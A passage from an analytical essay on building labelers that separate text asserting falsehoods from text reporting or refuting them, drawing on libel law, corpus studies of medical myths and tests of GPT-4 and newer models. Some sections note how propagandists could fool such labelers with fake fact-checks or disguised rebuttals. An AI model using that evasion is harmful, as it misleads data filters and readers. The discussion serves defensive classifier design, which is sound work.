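An article with false balance can assert a falsehood about the state of the debate. For example, an article might give a campaigner and an epidemiologist equal space and conclude that "scientists remain divided over whether vaccines cause autism". A labeler should record that the author is uncommitted to the claim that vaccines cause autism, but should flag the document on the row for the claim that scientists are divided, because the author asserts that claim and it is false. If the article merely prints the two views side by side, it only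 implies a live dispute, and the label should be as tentative as for any other insinuation.

The neutral reportage cases could mislead a labeler here. In *Edwards*, the court treated the scientists' denials as evidence that the newspaper had reported fairly. That is reasonable when two parties accuse each other and a reporter can't tell who is right. But when decades of research have answered a question, giving each side equal space can misrepresent the evidence, even if it treats both speakers fairly.

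### Reposts, invented quotations and fake fact-checks

When someone reposts the campaigner's blog without comment, the repost should get the same label as the original. Nobody can tell whether the reposter, whom Goffman might have called an animator of someone else's words, agrees with the blog. A labeler doesn't need to know, because the campaigner asserts a falsehood in the copied text, and a model trained on the repost is trained on the same words as a model trained on the original.

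A comment can show why someone shared a document. Instagram's policy, as quoted in *The unappreciated role of intent*, allows people to share hate speech to challenge it but asks them to make their purpose clear. "Look at what this man is telling parents" above the blog post would be some evidence of disapproval, and "This is false" would make it explicit.

An invented quotation is a false report even when the quoted claim is true. If a writer attributes "Vaccines do not cause autism" to a health minister who never said it, a labeler should flag the document for its false claim about the minister. The same applies to doctored video, such as YouTube's example of footage altered to make a candidate announce a withdrawal from a race. But a labeler should tolerate paraphrase and small slips in wording, just as *Edwards* protected journalists who reasonably and in good faith believed that they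 had conveyed a charge accurately. Where no recording or transcript exists, the quotation should be labeled "unverified".

A fake fact-check has the opposite structure. Its headline might read "Claim: vaccines don't cause autism. Verdict: FALSE." Its author quotes a true claim and asserts that it is false, using the vocabulary of debunking. It gets the same label as the campaigner's blog. A labeler that treated words such as "myth" and "debunked" as signs of a harmless document would miss it, and propagandists could learn to add those words. To catch a fake fact-check, a labeler has to know which side of the dispute is right.

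### Records of other people's lies

Court transcripts are meant to record everything witnesses say, including lies. If a defendant falsely testifies, "I was at home all evening", the defendant asserts a falsehood, but the court reporter certifies only that those words were said. The transcript is therefore best labeled as mentioning the falsehood, even if nobody in it challenges the defendant. Judges, however, make findings in their own voice, so a judge who believes the defendant and writes in a judgment, "The defendant was at home all evening", has asserted a falsehood in good faith.

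A separate protection, the fair report privilege, covers news reports of court cases. New York's version applies to a "fair and true report" of a judicial, legislative or other official proceeding. The report can contain errors if it leaves an average reader with much the same impression as the precise truth would, but it must be about the proceeding. In the Dominion case, only one of the disputed statements referred to a lawsuit, and in it Powell went on to say that all the machines were infected with vote-sharing software. Davis treated this as a claim about the machines, not the lawsuit, so the privilege did not cover it.

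Written documents can also shift from reporting a claim to asserting it. An article may open with "The lawsuit alleges that the company hid the deaths" and a few paragraphs later say "After hiding the deaths, the company promoted its chief scientist." A labeler has to decide whether "alleges" still covers the later sentence. If an ordinary reader would take that sentence as the writer's own account, the writer is committed to it. Attribution also does little to distance writers from a claim when they are its source. New York's courts deny the privilege to people who maliciously file false charges and then publicise them as news of a lawsuit.

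Reports can become misleading after publication. Cochrane (2026), in *Fair and accurate reporting of court proceedings*, describes a 2025 article in The Independent about a fraud suit against a British filmmaker. The accusers later withdrew the suit voluntarily. The newspaper added a note that the case had been dismissed at an early stage without a finding for either party, but did not mention the withdrawal. Cochrane, who was the filmmaker's solicitor, argues that the note left readers thinking there might be some truth in the allegations. The newspaper apologised in October 2026, paid damages and removed the article. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on the note. A labeler that checked only whether the case had been dismissed would have passed the note.

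The Enron emails, mentioned earlier as a small part of the Pile, are messages from one person to another, without even a trial to frame them. If an employee writes to a customer, "The plant is down for repairs", when it is running normally, that email asserts a falsehood, and the archive's later use as evidence does not change that. If another employee writes to a colleague, "Tell them the plant is down for repairs", the email is about deception, but its writer is being frank with the colleague and asserts nothing false. A labeler should flag the first email as a false assertion and at most mark the second as describing deception.

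In practice the labeler would probably do the reverse, because the second email looks incriminating and the first looks like any other message about repairs. Only the second email or an investigator's report would expose the first as a lie. Someone who uses the labeler to remove lies from a company archive may therefore remove the plans for the lies instead of the lies themselves.

### Textbooks that were wrong in good faith

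Many nineteenth-century physicians believed that foul air caused cholera. A textbook of the period that states this as fact asserts a falsehood, so a labeler of false claims should flag it, but a labeler of deception should not, since the author was passing on what many doctors sincerely believed. If a developer uses one label for both, the textbook will get the same treatment as a fraud.

A modern history that includes the sentence "Physicians taught that foul air caused cholera" mentions the theory without asserting it. But a historian may also explain the physicians' reasoning from their point of view, as in "The pattern was unmistakable. Foul air rose from the river, and the disease followed." Out of context, these sentences look like assertions of the theory. A labeler should read the surrounding paragraphs before deciding, because they show whose view the sentences express.

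The date matters as well. A reader who picks up a book printed in 1850 expects some of its claims to be outdated. If a website reproduces a chapter without the title page, neither readers nor models have that cue. The most useful label for the textbook would be "asserts a false claim, sincerely, in 1850", and a developer could keep the text and attach the date.

### Which cues should a labeler borrow?

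The institutions use many of the same cues and give them very different weights.

| Rule | Is naming the source enough? | Does the publisher need to correct the claim? | What else matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rule in US libel law | No | No, and a correction may show that the publisher had doubts | Harm to someone's reputation |
| Fair report privilege in New York | Only when reporting an official proceeding | No | Substantial accuracy |
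| Neutral reportage under *Edwards* | Yes, unless the publisher endorses or distorts the charge | No | A prominent accuser and a public figure as the target |
| YouTube's context exception | Often not | Often, though satire or public interest may do instead | Where the context appears |

*Edwards* is the best of the four models for deciding whether an author asserts a claim. It treats attribution in the ordinary way, as reporting a charge without endorsing it, and removes the protection when the publisher agrees with the charge. A labeler can drop the requirement that the accuser be prominent, because that concerns whether an accusation is news. A blogger who accurately quotes a neighbour is no more committed to the neighbour's claim than the New York Times was to the Society's.

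The fair report privilege adds a test of accuracy based on the reader's overall impression. YouTube's exception adds a requirement that context accompany the claim. YouTube also often requires a correction, which suits a platform worried about viewers better than a labeler trying to identify assertions. A developer may still decide that uncorrected lies are bad training material, but that decision should be made during filtering, and it is easier to make if the labeler hasn't already marked the reporter as a liar.

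YouTube has also had to turn judgments about parts of a video into one decision about the whole. Storyboard18's *YouTube loosens content moderation rules, citing 'public interest'*, drawing on training materials seen by the New York Times, reports that on topics such as elections, moderators now leave a video up unless more than half of it breaks the rules, up from a quarter. Under a similar rule for documents, the careful history of the vaccine scare with one wrong date would not be labeled deceptive, but neither would a long parenting blog with a single paragraph telling readers that vaccines cause autism.

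## How much web text that contains a false claim actually endorses it?

A labeler's precision depends on the balance between documents that endorse a false claim and documents that only mention it. The most direct figures on this balance come from *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), which reports a search of three public pretraining corpora for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims. In the largest corpus, most documents that took a side rejected the claim, but the balance varied greatly between claims.

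### Twelve medical claims in three corpora

The largest corpus was Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. The others were RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, and C4, an older and much smaller collection of web pages. Jia and colleagues represented each claim by a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and searched for documents containing both. The two words were unrelated on many of these pages, so the researchers kept only documents in which they appeared within 200 characters of each other (a sentence or two), up to 100 per pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled each document as supporting the claim, against it or unknown.

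The support ratio is the share of side-taking documents that endorse the claim:

support ratio = support / (support + against)

To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus endorse a claim, Jia and colleagues scaled up from the sample:

endorsing documents = support / (support + against + unknown) × share of documents with the keywords close together × number of documents with both keywords

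Suppose a million documents contain both keywords, the keywords are close together in a fifth of them, and GPT-4o marks 20 of 100 documents as supporting the claim, 45 as against it and 35 as unknown. The support ratio is 20/(20 + 45), or 31%. The estimated number of endorsing documents is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 40,000. The unknown documents reduce this estimate but don't affect the ratio.

| Claim | Support ratio in Dolma | Endorsing documents in Dolma | Refuting documents in Dolma | Ratio in RedPajama | Ratio in C4 |
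|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 | 10% | 4% |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 | 4% | – |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 | 35% | – |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 102,000 | 25% | 44% |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 | 57% | 50% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 | 56% | 75% |
| Magnets treat arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 | 54% | 95% |

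C4 has no figures for two of the claims because it predates COVID-19. The refuting column is calculated from the two columns before it. If the 46,000 documents endorsing a link between vaccines and autism are 31% of those that take a side, the other 69% come to 46,000 × 69/31, or about 102,000. A filter that deleted every document taking a side on that claim would remove more than two refutations for each endorsement. Over all twelve claims, the Dolma estimates add up to about 97,000 endorsements and 242,000 refutations, a combined endorsement rate of 29%, but the vaccine-autism and ivermectin claims account for three quarters of the endorsements.

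Few of the 102,000 refutations are likely to be formal fact-checks. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the ClaimReview project, which collects fact-checks from organisations around the world, supplied 236,954 records on all subjects. Exempting fact-checkers' websites from a filter would probably protect only a small part of these refutations.

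The microchip and magnet claims have the same estimated number of endorsements, 330, but about 7,900 documents refute the microchip claim and only 170 refute the magnet claim. Perhaps fact-checkers focus on alarming claims, and few people bother to dispute what sellers of magnetic bracelets say. This difference strongly affects how many of a labeler's flags are correct. The imaginary labeler in the earlier worked example caught 90% of assertions and wrongly flagged 14 of every 60 mentions. Among documents that take a side, about 88% of those it flagged on magnets would be real endorsements, compared with 63% on vaccines and autism and 14% on microchips.

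GPT-4o also sorted the endorsing documents in Dolma by type of site. They came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. The share of news articles may be inflated, because a labeler that mistook a quoted claim for the reporter's own would count ordinary news reports as endorsements.

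### How reliable are the ratios?

Each ratio comes from at most 100 documents. If all 100 took a side, the 95% margin of error around the 31% for vaccines and autism would be about nine percentage points, and if half were unknown it would be about 13. That is precise enough to separate the microchip and magnet claims, but not to rank vaccines and autism confidently below antiperspirants and breast cancer (43%). Jia and colleagues also found many duplicates, so 100 documents may come from far fewer independent writers. The C4 figures are the least reliable. The 58% ratio for autism and "MMS", a bleach that some people sell as a cure, corresponds to an estimated eight endorsing documents in the entire corpus.

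The unknown documents are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know what share of all documents containing a claim assert it. Jia and colleagues read some of them and found mostly junk, such as long lists of terms, but a neutral news report also belongs in this group because it takes no side. Among the six vaccine documents from earlier, the blog supports the claim, the fact-check opposes it, and the news report, the ruling and the history take no side. A labeler might count the consultation as opposed because the doctor corrects the patient. The support ratio would then be one in three, although only one document in six asserts the claim. Real support ratios probably exaggerate endorsement in the same way, by an amount that depends on how much of the unknown group is neutral mention rather than junk.

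GPT-4o may have confused mentioning a claim with asserting it. Jia and colleagues compared its grading of medical abbreviations with human judgments, but report no such check of its support and against labels. If it misread a tenth of the refutations as endorsements and made no other mistakes, a true ratio of 23% for vaccines and autism would have appeared as 31%. Its error rate was probably lower for microchips, since misreading a tenth of those refutations would have produced a ratio of about 10% even if nobody endorsed the claim. However, microchip debunkings may be unusually blunt and easy to recognise.

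The keyword search probably undercounts endorsements relative to rejections, because debunkers usually name the claim they are rejecting, while believers can allude to it. For example, the search would have missed the campaigner who wrote that a son stopped talking after "his jabs."

For comparison, Jia and colleagues tested a true claim, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 17% were against the claim, mostly because they described personal experiences. The 4% ratio for a false claim is low by comparison, and even well-established medicine attracts a fair amount of dissent.

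Existing human judgments of C4 pages measure something slightly different from endorsement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) draws on a benchmark in which people judged pages from an uncleaned version of C4 that search systems might return for health questions. It uses 229 helpful and 175 harmful documents on 27 questions, so 43% are harmful. But it kept only questions with at least one document of each kind, and a page had to be credible and useful as well as correct to count as helpful. The 43% therefore can't be used to check the ratios from Jia and colleagues.

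### Do models repeat the claims that their corpora endorse?

Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models about each claim in two ways. When the question was neutral ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?"), the models denied the claim in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"), they denied it in 54% and supported it in 31%. The models were small and are now well out of date, so the percentages matter less than whether the false answers followed the training data.

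Jia and colleagues found that false answers followed a claim's support ratio more closely than the estimated number of documents endorsing it. They scored each denial as 0, each neutral answer as 1 and each supportive answer as 2, and added up the scores for each claim. They then compared these totals with both measures using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. The correlation was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the estimated number of endorsing documents.

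The result makes sense, because pretraining rewards whichever continuation is more common after similar words, while the count largely reflects how much people write about a subject. But it is weak evidence, because with twelve claims a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 95% interval around 0.28 runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.74, which includes zero.

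Splitting the claims into low-ratio and high-ratio halves doesn't help much. OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but with six claims in each half, that is a difference of two points in total, and one answer changing from support to denial would erase it. Alpaca, a model built on LLaMA, showed a clearer rise, from 0.5 to 1.5.

The models' answers were consistent with the level of web support for some claims but not for others. The fluoride and magnet claims had the highest support ratios, and none of the three models with public training data denied either one. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations, even though at least 90% of the documents that take a side in every corpus reject the idea. A leading question can apparently draw out a false answer that few web documents endorse.

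Studies of political opinion have found stronger correlations. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) also used keyword searches, this time to find documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases. A language model then scored how far each document supported the court's decision. The opinions of two OLMo models correlated with those in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing correlations by eye. Llama 3 70B's opinions correlated at 0.53 with those in RedPajama and at 0.48 with those of surveyed Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the correlations for medical claims, 0.28 and −0.20, needs the same kind of test because both come from the same twelve claims.

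Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the balance of opinion as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. This equals twice the support ratio minus one, so the 31% for vaccines and autism would be −0.38. They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each corpus rather than searching for keywords, and they tested their labeler on 200 documents annotated by people.

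Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the training data correlated with models' own opinions at 0.88 on average. Eight issues are even fewer than twelve claims, but Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements, so chance variation in a model's answers mattered much less. They report an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the opinions by a matching amount. The issues also concern questions of value, such as whether to raise welfare spending. Models might follow the balance of opinion less closely on questions of fact, where other things in the corpus bear on the answer.

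### Social media, conspiracy theories and propaganda

Endorsement seems to be far more common on Twitter than in Dolma. Choi and Ferrara (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, collected 15,374 false claims about COVID-19 and retrieved the 100 tweets from 2020 and 2021 that best matched the wording of each. Their classifier labeled 195,922 tweets as supporting a false claim and 68,815 as opposing one, a support ratio of 74% when neutral and ambiguous tweets are excluded. In Dolma, the ratio was 13% for 5G and 30% for ivermectin.

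Part of this gap may come from the method. Matching on wording favours tweets that repeat a claim over rebuttals that word it differently, and many of the 15,374 claims may have been too obscure for anyone to rebut. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a ratio from web pages also holds for a corpus full of social media posts.

The best coding scheme for conspiracy theories comes from an older study, *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2021). Two people sorted 375 pages from search results into those that promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked it, mentioned it without a clear stance or didn't mention it. Most promoting pages came from social media and dedicated conspiracy sites, while debunking pages came from science sites and, less often, established news media. But search engines chose those pages, so their proportions are weak evidence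 of the proportions in a pretraining corpus.

Newer datasets on conspiracy theories often don't separate texts that endorse a claim from texts that only mention it. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, annotated only articles that promote conspiracy theories, which suits their study of conspiratorial reasoning but gives no ratio of endorsing to non-endorsing texts. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) uses a prompt to label whether a text "contains or reflects" statements related to a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, so a post mocking the theory could easily qualify.

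Research on propaganda mostly counts text by its source. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for long passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. They found such passages in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, another open corpus, and in 3.28% to 23.98% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of such sites would have missed most of the copies. But a match shows only that text was copied. The copied article may be true, and a foreign newspaper that quotes it at length may also match.

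*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supplied 0.36% of the pages in a large English web corpus in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rather than editorially independent ones rose from 39% to 93%. The latest jump in that share probably happened because independent outlets blocked the crawlers that collect web text. If publishers that refute medical falsehoods are also blocking crawlers while blogs and supplement shops remain open to them, newer corpora may have higher support ratios than Dolma. Applying Jia and colleagues' method to a recent crawl could test this.

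## How accurately do labelers tell asserted from mentioned falsehoods?

The imaginary labeler in the earlier worked examples wrongly flagged 14 of every 60 mentions, or about 23%. GPT-4 had almost the same error rate in 2024, when Gligorić and colleagues asked it whether replies to misinformation were using the false claims or only mentioning them. Their experiment is still the most direct test of the skill that a deception labeler needs. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of mistake still matter because some of them also appear in newer tests.

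### Refutations of vaccine misinformation

Gligorić and colleagues used the 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and rebuttals described earlier. Experts wrote the rebuttals in the hate speech pairs. In the misinformation pairs, the harmful statements were social media posts, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, and the rebuttals were either real posts or written by people recruited for the task. Two annotators read a sample of 160 texts and confirmed that the harmful statements used the harmful words and the rebuttals only mentioned them.

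The researchers gave the models two tasks. In the use–mention task, a model received a text with definitions of "use" and "mention" and had to choose which applied. In the misinformation task, the prompt asked whether the text was misinformation, without drawing the use–mention distinction. It defined misinformation as text that is inaccurate or that contains some truth but ignores critical facts. Most developers would probably start with a question like the second.

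| Model | Refutations taken for uses | Uses taken for mentions | Refutations labeled misinformation | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older fake-news classifier | not tested | not tested | 97.93% | 5.10% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 34.38% | 40.08% | 26.12% | 19.44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.05% | 49.76% | 22.11% | 13.85% |
| GPT-4 | 23.44% | 3.89% | 10.21% | 8.02% |

The fake-news classifier flagged refutations slightly more often than misinformation (97.93% against 94.90%), so a developer who used it as a filter would have deleted nearly all of both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparently strong result on the use–mention task mostly reflects a tendency to answer "mention", since it also took half of the real misinformation for mentions.

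GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.21% of refutations on the misinformation task. That is less than half its error rate on the use–mention task, even though nobody had told it about use and mention. One possible reason is that a refutation is accurate overall. A model that judges the accuracy of the whole sentence "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" can get the right answer without working out who is asserting what. That shortcut would help less with the news report that quotes a candidate on vaccines without comment.

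Understanding the distinction does seem to matter, though. GPT-4 labeled as misinformation 16.03% of the refutations it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.2% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that errors on one task carry over to the other. But confusingly worded replies could cause both errors separately, so the comparison on its own doesn't prove that fixing the first error would fix the second.

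All the mentions in these pairs are rebuttals. Of the six vaccine documents from earlier, only the fact-check and perhaps the doctor's half of the consultation have a close counterpart in the data. The experiment didn't measure error rates for neutral news reports, court rulings or histories, where the author gives a labeler fewer clues. It also used short texts, whereas a long web page may put a claim and its correction several paragraphs apart.

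### Topic words, politeness and quotation marks

To find out why a model wrongly flagged some refutations, Gligorić and colleagues compared their vocabulary with that of refutations the model correctly left unflagged. The wrongly flagged ones contained more topic words, such as "vaccine", "gene", "therapy", "mRNA" and "DNA". The others contained more words of strong disapproval, such as "fake", "lying", "lies" and "misleading". So the model was apparently reacting to the subject of a reply, and was more likely to recognize disagreement when it was blunt. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that safety training, which discourages models from producing health disinformation, also made them oversensitive to these topic words.

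The word most characteristic of the refutations that GPT-4 wrongly flagged was "please". Further down the same list come "wrong", "correct", "safe" and even "misinformation". The typical victim seems to have been a polite reply that explains how mRNA vaccines work and asks the poster to stop sharing wrong information, while a reply that called the post a pack of lies was safer. This is an unfortunate pattern for a pretraining filter, because a language model can learn more about vaccines from the explanation than from the insult. (Some of the difference may come from the mixture of sources, if the recruited writers were more polite than people arguing online for their own reasons.)

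Blunt disapproval is a real but weak cue that a post is refuting a falsehood. In the COVID-19 tweets mentioned earlier, Choi found more anger, disgust and sadness in posts opposing false claims than in posts supporting them. The differences were modest, and a classifier had decided which side each post was on. If it recognised angry rebuttals more reliably than calm ones, it would have exaggerated the gap. The finding does rule out the common shortcut of treating an angry tone as a sign of falsehood, which would penalise people who correct false claims. Anger is not a reliable sign of refutation either, since many anti-vaccine campaigners are also angry.

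GPT-4 labeled 25.00% of the refutations that contained quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 9.84% of the rest, even though quotation marks are the standard way to show that words belong to someone else. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 45.00% and 21.79%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers quote more severe language than they would paraphrase, because the marks distance them from it. The evidence is thin, because all three GPT models' error rates on the refutations with quotation marks were multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 of them. GPT-4's 25% may therefore amount to five texts.

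Tests on hate speech give similar results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the errors of three older open models on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences covering many kinds of hateful and harmless text. Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of the rebuttals that quoted hate speech and 80.47% of those that referred to it without quoting. The rates were 84.81% and 68.86% for Flan-T5, and 76.63% and 42.13% for Mistral. All three models did worse on quotations, probably because a quotation includes the entire hateful sentence, while a reference often omits part of it.

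Rewording a rebuttal only partly reduces the chance that such labelers will flag it. *DART* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer questions about differences between groups of people accurately. A hate detector flagged 68.4% of the answers whose hate scores had risen most, although 91.2% of these answers handled the differences appropriately. After another model rewrote the answers, the detector still flagged 46.2%. An answer that refutes a harmful claim usually has to state the claim, so some of the words that trigger a detector will remain after rewording.

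### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to fix GPT-4's mistakes by changing the prompt. They defined use and mention, and added that a text is not harmful if it quotes or paraphrases harmful language to rebut it. They also gave worked examples of each and told the model to reason step by step, deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before labeling the text. Together, these changes cut GPT-4's false positives on misinformation from 10.21% to 4.18%, but also lowered the share of real misinformation it caught from 91.98% to 89.57%.

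How good this accuracy is depends on the text being labeled. The last two columns of the table below apply GPT-4's error rates to the support ratios that Jia and colleagues estimated for Dolma (31% for vaccines and autism, 4% for microchips).

| Prompt | Refutations wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught | Precision, vaccines and autism | Precision, microchips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10.21% | 91.98% | 80% | 27% |
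| Definition and instruction | 7.33% | 89.57% | 85% | 34% |
| Worked examples | 5.28% | 86.09% | 88% | 40% |
| All of these, with step-by-step reasoning | 4.18% | 89.57% | 91% | 47% |

On vaccines and autism, a labeler using the full prompt would wrongly flag roughly 6,200 fewer of Dolma's refutations than one using the plain question, but miss about 1,100 more endorsements, which looks like a good trade. On microchips, refutations are so numerous that even with the full prompt, a labeler would be wrong about more than half of the documents it flagged. These are only illustrations, since GPT-4's error rates were measured on short replies, not web pages, and the calculation leaves out documents that take no side.

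The same prompt worked much less well on a weaker model. It cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positives from about 22% to 6%, but detection also fell, from about 86% to 63%. The prompt seems to have made the model flag less text overall, without making it much better at telling which text to flag. A developer using a small labeler to save money should therefore test the prompt on that labeler and measure both kinds of error, since the false positive rate alone would hide the drop in detection.

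A prompt that teaches a labeler to be lenient with rebuttals may also make it easier to fool, because people can disguise harmful content as a rebuttal, as Gligorić and colleagues warn. The fake fact-check described earlier, which declares a true claim false, would be an obvious test. Their pairs don't include any fake fact-checks, so the 4.18% and 89.57% were measured on text from people who weren't trying to fool the labeler.

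### Newer models, harder questions

No one appears to have published a rerun of the misinformation pairs on 2026 models. The closest test is in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which ran four current models on HateCheck in September 2026. All four are cheap enough for large labeling jobs, and their balanced accuracy (the average of a labeler's accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) was between 0.953 and 0.966. Rebuttals make up a sizeable share of HateCheck's harmless texts, so a model that misread nine in ten of the rebuttals that quote hate speech, as Llama-3 did, would struggle to score that high.

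Wang and Song's main finding was that high averages can hide uneven treatment. They inserted the names of seven groups into 421 sentence templates, changing nothing else. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 made this mistake, its explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described at least one of the matching sentences as an attack on a protected group.

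Wang and Song also gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. Although defining use and mention had helped GPT-4 a good deal, a model can apparently be given the right definition and still apply it unevenly. A labeler of falsehoods could have the same problem with different myths. Developers could test for this by putting many false claims into the same sentence templates ("The senator said that ...", "Everyone knows that ...") and checking whether the labels change with the claim.

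Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models on several narrower questions. One criterion covered surface wording and allowed mild, joking or quoted language unless it was severe or dominated the text. Another covered the author's intention and excluded quotation, criticism, reporting and neutral discussion, which makes it fairly close to asking whether the author is committed to what the text says.

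The models flagged too much on the wording criterion, including quoted and incidental language, but often flagged too little on the intention criterion. In a sample of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of those with a harmful intention, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. Both still judged more than 90% of all comments correctly, because most were harmless. On a set of texts that OpenAI had assembled to test moderation, they caught 90% and 80%, respectively.

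So a labeler built on a newer model might err in the opposite direction from GPT-4. If it is told not to flag people who only mention something bad, it may also fail to flag people who mean it. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, because GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels. It scored each text on six features, including the neutrality of the author's stance, and a formula turned the scores into a verdict. When five researchers labeled 200 of the texts, their majority verdict on intention matched the formula's 84% of the time. If few comments in a sample are really hostile, even a modest number of harmless ones that the formula wrongly labels hostile will lower the apparent detection rate.

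### Matching claims to their sources

Moderation tests usually require one verdict per text. The annotations in FactBank, the corpus of commitments introduced earlier, are much closer to the table a deception labeler would ideally fill in. Its annotators marked each event in a sentence, each source who takes a position on it, and the position, which can be certainly or probably true, certainly or probably false, or unknown. For example, the phasing out in "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers" is unknown for the author and true for the company.

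Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on 280 FactBank sentences in February 2025. In their more successful method, a small model trained to find events picked them out, and the language model then identified the sources and their positions. They scored the results with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best score for the author's commitments was 78.9%, from OpenAI's o1, which beat the previous best, set by a model trained specifically for the task. The best score for nested sources was 25.3%, from DeepSeek R1.

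R1's nested score was low partly because of how FactBank names sources. It records each one as a single word, so Trurit Inc. would become "Inc.", and a model that answered "Trurit" would get no credit. Without correcting for this, R1 scored 17.5%. Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the names into FactBank's style, which raised the score to 25.3%. They also showed GPT-4o the correct name and asked whether the model's answer referred to the same person or body, but the score rose only to 27.1%. Naming therefore explains about ten points, but not the remaining gap of about fifty points between R1's nested score and its 77.6% on the author's commitments.

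Another part of the explanation is that an answer had to match on the event, the source and the position all at once. A model that got each of the three right 65% of the time, independently, would match on all three only 27% of the time. The error analysis shows where R1 went wrong:

- 123 of its 326 errors on nested sources concerned the source.
- 77 were events that it missed.
- The other 126 were events that it wrongly added and positions that it got wrong. The paper's text and its table disagree about which of these accounts for 73 errors and which for 53.

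On either count, fewer than a quarter of R1's errors were cases where it identified the right source and event but gave the wrong position. Some of those may not matter to a deception labeler. If Mary said that something will happen, FactBank's rules class her position on the future event as unknown, while R1 tended to answer that she presented it as true or probable. Most people would say that Mary committed herself to a prediction. Similarly, in 13 of the source errors, FactBank's answer was the pronoun "it" and R1 gave the company's name, which is arguably more useful.

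The worrying errors are the 50 in which R1 confused the author with a nested source. Given "'Vaccines cause autism,' the candidate told a crowd on Friday", a labeler that makes this mistake will blame the reporter for the candidate's claim. The reverse mistake would excuse a reporter who made the claim personally. These 50 were only 15% of R1's errors on nested sources, and source errors as a whole were the largest group.

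The two headline figures don't quite measure what a developer needs. A deception labeler would have an easier task than finding every event in a document, because it would only have to find the sources who take a position on a particular false claim. The 78.9% figure also combines events that authors report in their own voice with events that they attribute to someone else. The most useful figure would be how often a model marks the author as committed to a claim that only a nested source makes. Murzaku and Rambow don't report it, and their models are old enough that someone would need to measure it on newer ones.

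### Checking the claim instead of the speaker

A model that has correctly found the source may still answer a different question from the one it was asked. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. One of its 13 tasks presents a statement of the form "I believe that X" and asks whether the speaker believes X. The correct answer is always yes, but the models answered yes 92.1% of the time when X was true and only 54.4% when X was false.

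The models did better when a third person held the false belief, answering 80.7% of questions correctly. This case is more relevant to labeling, since documents usually report what someone else thinks, such as a senator or a patient, but one error in five is still a lot on such a simple question. The researchers later expanded the study to 24 models, and according to Stanford (2025), even the most powerful ones often failed to recognise that a person held a false belief.

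In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put the first-person question to ten open models in 18 phrasings, including "I was told" and "I read online". With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. One would expect this pattern if the truth of the claim affected the models' answers, since a person who doubts a false claim is right to doubt it.

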